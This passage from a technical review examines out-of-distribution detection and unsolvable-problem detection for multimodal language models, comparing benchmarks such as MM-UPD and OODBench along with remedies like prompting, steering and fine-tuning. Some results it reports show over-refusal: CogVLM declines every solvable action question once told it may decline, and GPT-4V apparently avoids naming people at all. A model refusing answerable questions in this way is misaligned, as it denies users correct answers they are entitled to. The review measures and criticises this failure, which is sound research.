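| MCM, NINCO | 79.8% | 20 | 495 | 3.9% |
| A detector that misses nothing | 0% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |

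A better detector catches more outliers but raises just as many false alarms, because the threshold is still set to accept 95% of ID images. Even at an FPR95 of zero, five in six flags are wrong. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much disruption each flag causes. A doctor who can dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds may not mind 495 of them, but a production line that stopped for each one would be unusable.

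With MCM, 43 outliers remain among about 9,450 accepted images, so their share falls from 1% to 0.45%. Users therefore can't assume that the detector has removed all the outliers.

For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 57 of the 100 outliers, the detector could raise only 57 false alarms, which means accepting 99.4% of ID images. FPR95 is measured at 95% acceptance, so a user with rare outliers needs the error rate at 99% or 99.9% acceptance, measured on enough ID images to estimate it.

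## Unsolvable problem detection: when the model should decline to answer

Nearly every detector described so far gives an image a score, and someone chooses the threshold. A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and replies in free text, either answering or saying that it can't, so there may be no score to threshold. There may be no label list either, because people also ask such models how many chairs are in a room or what a sign means. An operator can put a label list in the prompt and use the model as an ordinary detector, but most users don't. The image may also be ordinary while the question is about something it doesn't show.

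*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a task in which a model should withhold its answer when the problem has no correct one. It uses multiple-choice questions, which keeps the scoring manageable, and distinguishes three faults. In absent answer detection, the options are sensible but the right one is missing. In incompatible answer set detection, the options are unrelated to the question. In incompatible visual question detection, the question doesn't fit the image. The table gives an invented example of each.

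| Problem | Image | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | A dog on a beach with a stick in its mouth | What is the dog carrying? | Stick, ball, shoe, fish |
| Missing answer | The same dog | What is the dog carrying? | Ball, shoe, fish |
| Irrelevant options | The same dog | What is the dog carrying? | Monday, Friday, Sunday |
| Mismatched image | A piano | What is the dog carrying? | Stick, ball, shoe, fish |

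The options work like a very short label list. A stick resembles near OOD when the options are a ball, a shoe and a fish, and far OOD when they are weekdays. Changing the options would not help with the piano, because the question assumes a dog. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) nevertheless treats the mismatched image as the closest of the three to its own anomaly test, which generates its data as the older OOD literature does. This comparison also makes sense, because the piano is an outlier among pictures of dogs.

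In all three cases, the question is unanswerable because the problem is flaw­ed, not because the model lacks knowledge. Even a model that correctly identifies the stick should decline to answer if the options don't include it.

### Building MM-UPD from MMBench

The MM-UPD test reuses questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that groups questions by ability, such as reading text or predicting what happens next. Miyai and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the images, then removed a few more by hand.

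For the missing-answer problems, they deleted the correct option and dropped questions that originally had only two options. They also dropped ambiguous cases, such as a question about how the people in a picture were related, where "colleagues" was too close to the deleted answer, "friends", to count as wrong. This left 820 problems. For the irrelevant options, they shuffled the answer sets among the questions and removed accidental fits, which left 919. For the mismatched images, they excluded questions that suit almost any picture, such as "Which mood does this image convey?", and shuffled the rest, which left 356.

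The irrelevant-options problems probably test vision least. A reader can tell without looking at the picture that "Monday" isn't something a dog carries. The GPT-4 filter doesn't prevent this, because it only removed questions whose right answer GPT-4 could find from the text alone.

Miyai and colleagues ask each question several times with the options in rotated order, and the model passes only if it responds correctly every time. A model that declines 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass only 73% of three-option problems. GPT-4o-mini judges any reply that simple text matching can't classify. When the correct option has been deleted, a reply that names it also counts as correct, because it rejects the options listed.

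### Scoring both halves of a pair

Each unsolvable question is paired with a solvable version. Standard accuracy is the share of solvable questions the model answers correctly, and unsolvable problem detection (UPD) accuracy is the share of unsolvable questions it declines to answer. Dual accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does both.

| | Declines the unsolvable twin | Answers it anyway | Total |
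|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the solvable question | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Wrong on the solvable question | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Standard accuracy is 80%, UPD accuracy is 30% and dual accuracy is 22%. In 58 of the 100 pairs, the model answers the solvable version correctly but fails to decline the unsolvable one. In another 8, it declines the unsolvable version but gets the solvable one wrong. It may be unable to answer either version of these, which is why Miyai and colleagues don't rely on UPD accuracy alone. A model that declines every question has a UPD accuracy of 100% and one that never declines has a UPD accuracy of zero, but both have a dual accuracy of zero.

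If $a$ is the standard accuracy and $u$ the UPD accuracy, both in percent, then dual accuracy $d$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a + u - 100) \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(a, u)$$

Here that means between 10% and 30%. Miyai and colleagues use accuracy on the solvable questions as a practical ceiling. They measure it with MMBench's original prompt, which instructs the model to reply with only the letter of an option.

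### From LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL

The next table shows dual accuracy when the prompt doesn't mention declining. The "ceiling" is for the solvable twins of the missing-answer problems.

| Model | Ceiling | Missing answer | Irrelevant options | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 50.5% | 48.9% | 55.3% |
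| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 52.4% | 60.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 45.6% | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7% | 32.2% | 46.1% | 71.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 answers about three quarters of the solvable questions but hardly ever declines to answer. Miyai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that text-only language models may choose the least incorrect option instead of one that is clearly right. A softmax over a fixed set of classes has the same problem, because comparing the options only with one another always puts one of them first, even if none is correct.

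In the paper's first version, GPT-4V and LLaVA-NeXT-34B outperformed the other models. In the revised version, which covers 22 models, GPT-4V has the best results on missing answers and irrelevant options when the prompt doesn't mention declining. Miyai and colleagues think OpenAI's safety work on refusals helped. On questions about celebrities, GPT-4V declined 89.4% of the missing-answer problems but answered only 56.4% of the solvable ones correctly, compared with 84.0% for LLaVA-1.5. It probably tended to avoid naming people at all, so part of its advantage may have little to do with detecting faulty questions. On questions that compare attributes of objects, it declined only 4.5% of the missing-answer problems.

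Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, has the best result on mismatched images. Its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 37.1%, so performance on this problem improved quickly. On missing answers, the score rose from 11.5% to 32.2%, which is still far below the ceiling.

Miyai and colleagues conclude that performance on MMBench has little to do with performance on MM-UPD. This holds when the prompt doesn't mention declining, with correlations below 0.3. But when the prompt tells the model it may decline, the correlation between the ceiling and dual accuracy on missing answers rises to about 0.65, so stronger models do tend to be better at this task under that prompt.

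### Giving the model a way out

The simplest remedies change the prompt, either by adding an option such as "None of the above" or by telling the model what to reply if no option is right or the image doesn't fit the question. Miyai and colleagues add the same text to the solvable questions, so a model that declines to answer too often loses standard accuracy. The table gives dual accuracy on missing answers.

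| Model | No remedy | Extra option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 50.5% | 29.9% | 55.1% |
| InternVL2-40B | 43.5% | 55.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4V | 52.4% | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% |

The instruction improved 21 of the 22 models on questions with missing answers, and the extra option improved 19. LLaVA-1.5 therefore failed partly because it had not been told that it could decline.

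LLaVA-NeXT-34B did much worse with the extra option. The paper's first version suggests that the model's training data contained no questions with "None of the above" as the answer. Another possible cause is that the extra-option prompt also tells the model to reply with only a letter, which prevents it from objecting in words. On attribute comparisons, this prompt raised the model's standard accuracy from 56.8% to 75.0% and lowered its UPD accuracy from 25.0% to 4.5%. Both changes would be expected if the prompt pushed the model towards picking a letter.

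In the first version's tests, the instruction raised UPD accuracy but lowered standard accuracy for most models, because they began declining solvable questions too. CogVLM was the extreme case, going from always answering questions about actions to always declining them. Its standard accuracy on these questions fell from 91.8% to zero, while its UPD accuracy rose from zero to 100%.

### Reasoning and second thoughts

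A model that must answer immediately has little chance to detect that something is wrong. Miyai and colleagues therefore tried chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and self-reflection, in which it reviews its own answer. Both methods helped models whose language component was weak at refusing. Other models were weak at visual understanding, and reasoning in words is unlikely to help them much, because it won't correct an error such as mistaking a stick for a ball.

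*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a method similar to self-reflection. The model sees its own answer in a second pass and estimates the probability that it is correct. The system withholds the answer if this probability is too low. Hasanov and colleagues compared this method with other remedies on LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a smaller member of the LLaVA-NeXT family.

| Remedy | Missing answer: standard / UPD / dual | Mismatched image: standard / UPD / dual |
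|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% / 32.3% / 24.6% | 76.3% / 78.1% / 53.4% |
| Instruction | 75.7% / 56.1% / 37.7% | 63.0% / 97.1% / 52.3% |
| Second look at the answer | 59.2% / 77.7% / 38.7% | 78.3% / 76.6% / 54.9% |
| Threshold on maximum softmax probability | 61.6% / 78.7% / 41.3% | 78.3% / 76.3% / 54.7% |
| Steering | 80.4% / 40.9% / 30.2% | 75.1% / 84.6% / 57.6% |

In the missing-answer setting, the second look makes the model lose more than a quarter of its right answers to solvable questions. Dual accuracy still rises by 14 points because the model gains even more on the unsolvable ones.

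Some of these figures are inconsistent. With the instruction and a mismatched image, a standard accuracy of 63.0% and a UPD accuracy of 97.1% imply a dual accuracy of at least 60.1%, but the paper reports 52.3%. Perhaps only dual accuracy requires success in every rotation of the options. Also, withholding answers can't raise standard accuracy or lower UPD accuracy, but both happen in the mismatched-image column. The rows with a threshold must have started from a slightly different run, so differences of a point or two there aren't meaningful.

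### Putting the threshold back

Like OOD detection, unsolvable problem detection requires a system to reject what it shouldn't handle without losing accuracy on the rest. Dual accuracy measures both on matched pairs. But a plain free-text answer has no threshold for the operator to adjust. A hospital that finds a CLIP-based detector too lenient can raise the threshold and know from a sample of ID images how many more ID images it will reject. With an instruction, the hospital can only reword the text and run the test again, and the effect may be drastic. In Hasanov and colleagues' experiments on UNK-VQA, another test with unanswerable questions, an instruction to abstain raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 93.8% but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 6.1%.

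A threshold can be used again if the model's output probabilities are available. Hasanov and colleagues take the maximum softmax probability over the words the model generates, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel did over classes, and reject the answer if that probability is low. This score, the oldest in the field, ties for the best dual accuracy on missing answers in their comparison, at 41.3%. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) mentions a related approach that uses the probabilities of the first output token to predict whether the model should respond. It also mentions selective visual question answering, which measures how a system's error rate changes as it answers a larger share of questions.

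Such a curve is more useful than a single dual accuracy when unsolvable questions are rare, because dual accuracy gives solvable and unsolvable questions equal weight. If 100 of 10,000 questions have a missing answer, the figures in the table imply that the threshold on softmax probability catches about 46 more of the 100 than no remedy does. It also loses about 1,930 right answers, or 42 for every additional unsolvable question caught. The instruction loses about 22 per catch. Steering loses only 8, although it has the lowest dual accuracy of the four remedies on missing answers. A more lenient threshold might lose as few per catch, but we can't tell from one operating point per method.

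### Changing the model

Steering changes the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few active "features" from a large set. They ran LLaVA on solvable and deliberately broken questions and looked for features that were more active when it rightly declined, or when it rightly answered. If $h$ is the activation vector at one layer, steering replaces it with

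$$\tilde{h} = h + g(x)\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

where $v_A$ adds up the directions of the three features most closely tied to declining, and $v_C$ does the same for answering. The strength $\alpha$ is fixed in advance, and $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows when the declining features are already active. The model's weights don't change.

Steering strength can be adjusted like a threshold, but less conveniently, because each new setting requires running the model again and may change the answers. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improves on the abstention prompt in all three parts of MM-UPD, but in dual accuracy this is true only when the system uses both together. Steering alone does worse than the prompt on missing answers (30.2% vs. 37.7%) and irrelevant options (45.5% vs. 50.5%).

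Its weakness on missing answers is a little surprising, since the broken questions included some with the right option removed. The selection step may explain this, because the declining features come only from broken questions that the unsteered model already detected. If that model rarely detects a missing answer, few questions of that type would be selected.

In the first version of their paper, Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, on 10,000 examples. Of these, 60% were solvable questions, 20% had a missing answer and 20% had a mismatched image. The table shows dual accuracy for the 34B model.

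| Remedy | Missing answer | Irrelevant options | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Instruction | 55.2% | 61.9% | 72.5% |
| Training | 63.8% | 73.3% | 70.2% |

Training worked best for two of the three problems and needed no special prompt. A larger share of unsolvable examples in the training data improved UPD accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. The operator therefore still has to choose a trade-off between the two, but before training.

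The training examples contained no irrelevant options, because examples with missing answers and mismatched images already taught the model to reject those. When irrelevant options were the only unsolvable examples in training, dual accuracy was 74.4% on that problem, but 45.2% on missing answers and 26.7% on mismatched images, both lower than without this training. The model seems to have learned to decline to answer only when the options are obviously irrelevant.

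In *CLIP-UP* (2025), Hasanov and colleagues describe a method that takes a signal from CLIP about how well the image and text match, and feeds it to an otherwise frozen model through a few trained components. This suits mismatched images, but it should help less when the answer is missing, because the image and question still match.

### Questions without answer options

MM-UPD's questions are multiple choice, so the correct answer can be missing from the options, which can't happen when the model answers in free text. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026) therefore uses only the mismatched images from MM-UPD and leaves out the other two parts. Its own categories include questions with a false premise, questions about things the image can't show, questions nobody can answer and tasks the model can't perform. The paper also trains models to decline, and reports that refusal rates stayed low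 in its check of general abilities. This suggests that the training didn't cause excessive refusal, but it doesn't show that the answers are as accurate as before.

Other tests have replaced the shuffled questions with more natural ones. For *MoHoBench* (2025), four models wrote nearly 800,000 candidate unanswerable questions about roughly 50,000 images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) alters answerable questions to make them unanswerable, taking them from MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, and from a set of long documents. Miyai and colleagues had decided against using MMMU because the models of the time got too many of its ordinary questions wrong for a refusal to mean much.

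*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that some existing tests ask the model outright whether a question is answerable, which users don't do. The paper's own test uses unedited photographs and compares how many unanswerable questions the model catches when given only the image and the question with how many it catches when asked to say yes or no to whether the question is answerable. The difference helps show whether the model fails to notice the problem or notices it but doesn't act on it. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar difference on MM-UPD, where an instruction raised its dual accuracy on mismatched images from zero to 31.7%.

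Results for newer models depend heavily on the type of flaw. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models point out flaws in their input. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 88.0% of mismatches between text and image, but only 34.0% of ambiguous questions and 25.7% of missing instructions. On 50 inputs with two flaws each, the Qwen3-VL models found at least one flaw about three quarters of the time, but the best rate for finding both was 27%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with dual accuracy, because they don't include a solvable version of each question. They suggest that a mismatched image, the flaw closest to classic OOD detection, is now among the easier ones to detect, and that a model that detects it may still answer an ambiguous question.

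## Multimodal language models as detectors and as the models under test

A multimodal language model can contribute to OOD detection without processing the test images. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a model to generate names for possible outliers in advance, then use CLIP for the scoring. Their method, MM-OOD, extends EOE, which gets its names from a text-only language model.

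### What the model sees and what it has to suggest

For near OOD, MM-OOD shows the model the name and one photograph of each listed class. It picks the image whose CLIP vector is closest to the average for all available images of the class. The prompt asks for categories that look similar but belong to a different group, and gives sample answers, such as gray wolf, black stone and red panda for "husky dog".

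Xu and colleagues call the method zero-shot, but this part of it needs photographs of every listed class, which Miyai and colleagues' definition of zero-shot rules out.

For far OOD, showing the model ID photographs gave disappointing results, because it kept suggesting things that resembled them. MM-OOD uses a synthetic picture of an outlier instead:

1. GPT-4 sorts the listed classes into broad categories.
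2. LLaVA-1.5 proposes outlier names, and the method picks the one least like the category.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture of that outlier.
4. LLaVA looks at the picture and suggests the final names.

A user who doesn't know which kind of outlier to expect can take half the names from each procedure.

CLIP then compares each test image with the $K$ listed names and the $L$ suggested ones, using EOE's score. The published formula has no temperature, which amounts to a temperature of 1. If $s$ is the highest similarity with a listed name, $n$ the highest with a suggested name and $\bar{s}$ the average over all names, the score is approximately

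$$S(x) \approx \frac{0.75 + s - 0.25\,n - 0.75\,\bar{s}}{K+L}$$

Raising a suggested name's fit by 0.04 therefore lowers the score only as much as reducing a listed name's fit by 0.01. Even a perfect suggestion has a limited effect.

### How much the suggestions help

The table shows FPR95 on near OOD, with ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 taking turns as the ID set.

| Method | ImageNet-10 as ID | ImageNet-20 as ID | Average |
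|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.72% | 9.05% | 7.39% |
| EOE | 7.01% | 6.37% | 6.69% |
| MM-OOD | 3.84% | 5.18% | 4.51% |
| True OOD names | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.20% |

MM-OOD clearly improves on EOE here. Xu and colleagues don't compare MM-OOD with NegLabel, whose own paper reports 5.10% and 4.60% on the same two tasks, an average of 4.85%. A fixed dictionary therefore does almost as well as a model that processes photographs. The last row shows that better names could still remove nearly all the errors.

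On far OOD with short lists of birds, cars, foods and pets, MM-OOD had an average FPR95 of 1.43%, compared with 1.65% for EOE and 1.59% for the raw maximum similarity. All of the improvement over EOE came from the food list, where FPR95 fell from 2.22% to 1.12%. On the other three lists, MM-OOD averaged 1.54% and EOE 1.46%. EOE reached 0.21% on these four lists in its own paper, but Xu and colleagues ran it with LLaVA as its language model. The raw maximum similarity also did worse in their tests than in the EOE paper, so the language model may not be the only difference.

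Two further experiments suggest that the model's visual reasoning matters less than the method's name implies. On the bird list, random WordNet words gave an FPR95 of 4.30%, compared with 3.90% for LLaVA's suggestions. On the food list, replacing LLaVA-1.5 with the newer Qwen2-VL raised MM-OOD's FPR95 from 1.12% to 3.65%.

The ImageNet-1k results are the most worrying. MM-OOD's best average was 57.34%, against 58.27% for EOE in the same setting. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method scales, but their comparison leaves out MCM. Ming and colleagues reported 42.74% for MCM on the same four OOD sets with the same size of CLIP model, and NegLabel had 25.40%. Part of the gap may come from differences in implementation. Still, the suggested names seem to make detection worse overall when the list of classes is long, perhaps because something that resembles one listed class often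 resembles or belongs to another.

### Cost per image

The language model runs only once per label list. With 12 suggestions for each of 101 foods, a new image needs one pass through CLIP's image encoder and 1,313 vector comparisons instead of 101. The extra comparisons add almost no time, since NegLabel's 10,000 take about a millisecond. Xu and colleagues report total running times of about 125 minutes for MM-OOD and 120 for EOE on one GPU, but don't separate the time for generating suggestions from the time for scoring.

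Asking a multimodal language model about every image is far slower than running a CLIP-based detector such as NegLabel. Running times published with OODBench, the test described below, imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B takes about 0.11 seconds of GPU time per yes-or-no question, or 0.82 seconds if it reasons step by step. NegLabel processed 962 images per second in Tang and colleagues' tests, which is roughly a hundred times faster than Qwen without step-by-step reasoning, although the hardware may differ. Each yes-or-no question also covers only one class name, so a list of a thousand names would require a thousand questions or one very long prompt.

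### Which outputs can take a threshold

MM-OOD produces an ordinary CLIP score, so an operator can choose a threshold for it as for MCM. If the operator instead asks a multimodal language model whether an image fits the label list, the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" can serve as a score, much like the word probabilities that Hasanov and colleagues used:

$$S(x) = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

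A model that always writes the likelier of the two words is applying a threshold of zero to this score.

Any formula that turns a model's internal activations into a single number can also give a score to compare with a threshold. *CLASP* (2026) selects layers of a vision-language model for zero-shot OOD detection. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give.

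An OOD score for a multimodal language model has to account for the question as well as the image. *FilterRAG* (2025) treats the input as a pair $(x_v, x_t)$ of image and text, in which the image, the text or their combination may be OOD, and compares a score for the pair with a threshold. Checking the image and text separately would miss the cases in MM-UPD where the image doesn't match the question.

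### Defining OOD when nobody knows the training data

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the multimodal language models themselves. This requires a definition of OOD that works without access to the training data, which most developers don't disclose. Lin and colleagues reject the traditional approach of collecting categories the model has never seen, because training data from the open web cover such an open-ended range that nobody can verify a category is missing. Even extremely rare things may have appeared in the training data, and testing on them would reveal little about how the model performs in ordinary use.

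In OODBench, a photograph and an object in it form an OOD pair if the model has probably not learned to connect the two well. This can happen because the object is neither the main subject nor related to that subject, or because it has an unusual form, like a skateboard shaped like a cake, even though the model may have seen thousands of normal skateboards. The model should still recognise the object, so OODBench measures robustness and gives no credit for declining to answer.

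To find such pairs, Lin and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often an image $x$ and a description $c$ occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log \frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

When CLIP has to match an image with its caption in training, the probability that a given caption is the true one is proportional to $p(c \mid x)/p(c)$, and a perfectly trained model must reproduce these ratios with its softmax. Taking logarithms gives its score,

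$$f(x,c) = \tau\,\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) + b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ is the same for every description of the image. A low score relative to other descriptions then means that captions of such pictures seldom mention the object.

The photographs come with objects already labelled by people. COCO and LVIS supply everyday scenes, and nuScenes and Cityscapes supply street scenes. CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text, score each labelled object. Each model flags the object if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Objects that both models flag form the hard set, OOD-H, and objects that only one flags form the simpler set, OOD-S. Lin and colleagues then check samples by hand. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on about 20,000 pairs.

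### How far accuracy falls

For each pair, the model answers two questions, such as "Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?" The objects in the OOD sets are present in the images, so the correct answers are "yes" and "no". The table shows accuracy over both questions, and recall, which is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model gets right.

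| Model | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD-S | Accuracy, OOD-H | Recall, ID | Recall, OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% | 84.28% | 41.46% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% | 93.26% | 57.11% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% | 94.65% | 70.22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% | 88.31% | 49.61% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% | 93.14% | 65.89% |
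| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% | 95.68% | 71.00% |

(The paper appears to swap precision and recall for Qwen2.5-VL, because only the reverse order fits its accuracy. The table corrects this.)

All ten models that Lin and colleagues tested are 22 to 33 percentage points less accurate on OOD-H than on ID pairs, and chance accuracy is 50%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so these figures don't describe the strongest current ones. For at least one model, Qwen2.5-VL, OOD-H is no harder than OOD-S.

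Recall is more informative than accuracy here. LLaVA-NeXT recognised only 41% of the objects in OOD-H, but it correctly answered "no" to about 85% of the negative questions. It must therefore have answered "no" to both questions for at least 43% of the objects, which is a contradiction. The scoring can't detect this because it is based only on whether each reply contains the word "yes" or "no". In one published example, GPT-4o misses a book and answers the negative question with "No, the image does not contain a book", which is scored as correct.

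The same problem affects the results for step-by-step reasoning, which raised accuracy on OOD-H from 63.54% to 73.45% for Gemini and from 59.05% to 69.26% for InternVL2. Recall fell slightly for both models, so the whole gain came from the negative questions. For GPT-4o, reasoning lowered accuracy on ID pairs from 91.95% to 78.13%.

OODBench also includes counting and comparison tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy at saying whether an object is present fell from 94.84% on ID images to 76.38% on OOD-H, and its accuracy at counting fell from 48.26% to 36.00%. Its accuracy at comparing the numbers of two kinds of object, where it got credit only if its count was also right, fell from 30.83% to 24.36%. Counting was already poor on ID images, so much of the difficulty of these tasks doesn't come from the images being OOD.

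### Unfamiliar or just hard to see?

The selection rule flags many ordinary objects. Only one category can score highest, so in a photograph with five kinds of labelled object, at least four fail the ranking condition. If the scores are probabilities that add up to one over the categories, the threshold should have almost no effect under the rule as written. But lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced the hard set for nuScenes from 9,882 questions to 4,274, so Lin and colleagues probably relied mainly on the threshold in practice.

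The threshold also favours the main subject. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, an object's probability falls below 5% when another category's similarity is about 0.03 higher. An ordinary book can fall below 5% because a television fits the photograph better. The definition does cover objects unrelated to the main subject, but such an object may be familiar to the model and just small or half hidden.

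Selecting pairs with low scores also selects labelling errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, and the rule selects 90% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, about 4% of the selected labels are wrong. All ten models scored below 50% on the LVIS part of OOD-H, so they tended to deny the object consistently. A few wrong labels can't explain this alone, but checking every image, as was done for NINCO, would help to establish the cause.

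Lin and colleagues address the question of difficulty directly by comparing OODBench with a set of hard examples. They ran an object detector, YOLOv8, on COCO and selected objects on which it was uncertain. Only 206 of the 5,079 COCO pairs in the full version of OOD-H were also in this set, or about 4% (the paper prints 0.0406%). The models failed differently on the two sets as well:

| Model | Drop in accuracy on hard examples | Drop in accuracy on OOD-H |
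|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 33.16 points | 15.45 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.65 points | 17.64 points |
| GPT-4o | 10.84 points | 22.80 points |
| InternVL2-8B | 7.71 points | 27.65 points |
| Gemini | 5.96 points | 25.06 points |

The average drops across nine models are almost equal, at 19.2 points for the hard examples and 18.8 for OOD-H. But the drops on OOD-H vary less between models. The two sets of drops have a correlation of −0.65, which isn't quite significant at the 5% level with only nine models.

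The comparison shows that OODBench doesn't simply collect objects that are hard for a detector, but it doesn't show that the objects are unfamiliar. YOLOv8 detects individual objects, while CLIP compares the whole picture with a name, so they should fail in different cases. A small book in sharp focus in the corner of a picture may be easy for YOLOv8 but hard for CLIP. A better control would compare each selected book with an equally large and visible book that is the main subject of its photograph.

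Another check uses models whose training data are known. Lin and colleagues applied their selection rule to COCO's training images and searched the accompanying text in the training data of 50 open models for the selected objects. For 49 of the models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the object in at most 5% of the pairs. This supports their claim that training tends to neglect secondary objects. However, the photographs were in the training data, and the models could have learned what a book is from other pictures, so the check doesn't show that the objects' categories were missing from training.

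The statistical conclusion is also too strong. Lin and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would pass, which assumes that the 50 models are independent. But the models come from only 14 families, and models in the same family often share training data. If each family counted as one observation, the lower limit would be about 77% even if all 14 passed.

Lin and colleagues can only check how closed models behave. GPT-4o and Gemini lose about as much accuracy on OODBench as two open models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, but any difficult test could produce this result.

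They also replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other image–text models, which changed the tested models' accuracy by at most about two points, so the benchmark doesn't depend on one particular pair of selectors. Their reason for using two selectors is less convincing. They tried one to four, found that accuracy was generally lowest with two, and concluded that two came closest to the models' true OOD data. This assumes, without showing it, that low accuracy means the data are OOD.

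### One photograph, two definitions

The photograph with the overlooked book shows a living area with a television and a dining table. Suppose a user wants pictures of office supplies, and the label list includes "book" but neither "television" nor "dining table". If one listed object is enough to make a picture ID, a detector should accept this photograph. In OODBench, the same photograph paired with "book" is OOD, because CLIP and BLIP-2 match the photograph to "book" only weakly.

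If a detector's list of labels contains only dog breeds, a photograph of a television is OOD and the detector should reject it. In OODBench, the same photograph paired with the label "television" may well be ID, because the television is prominent and easy to recognise.
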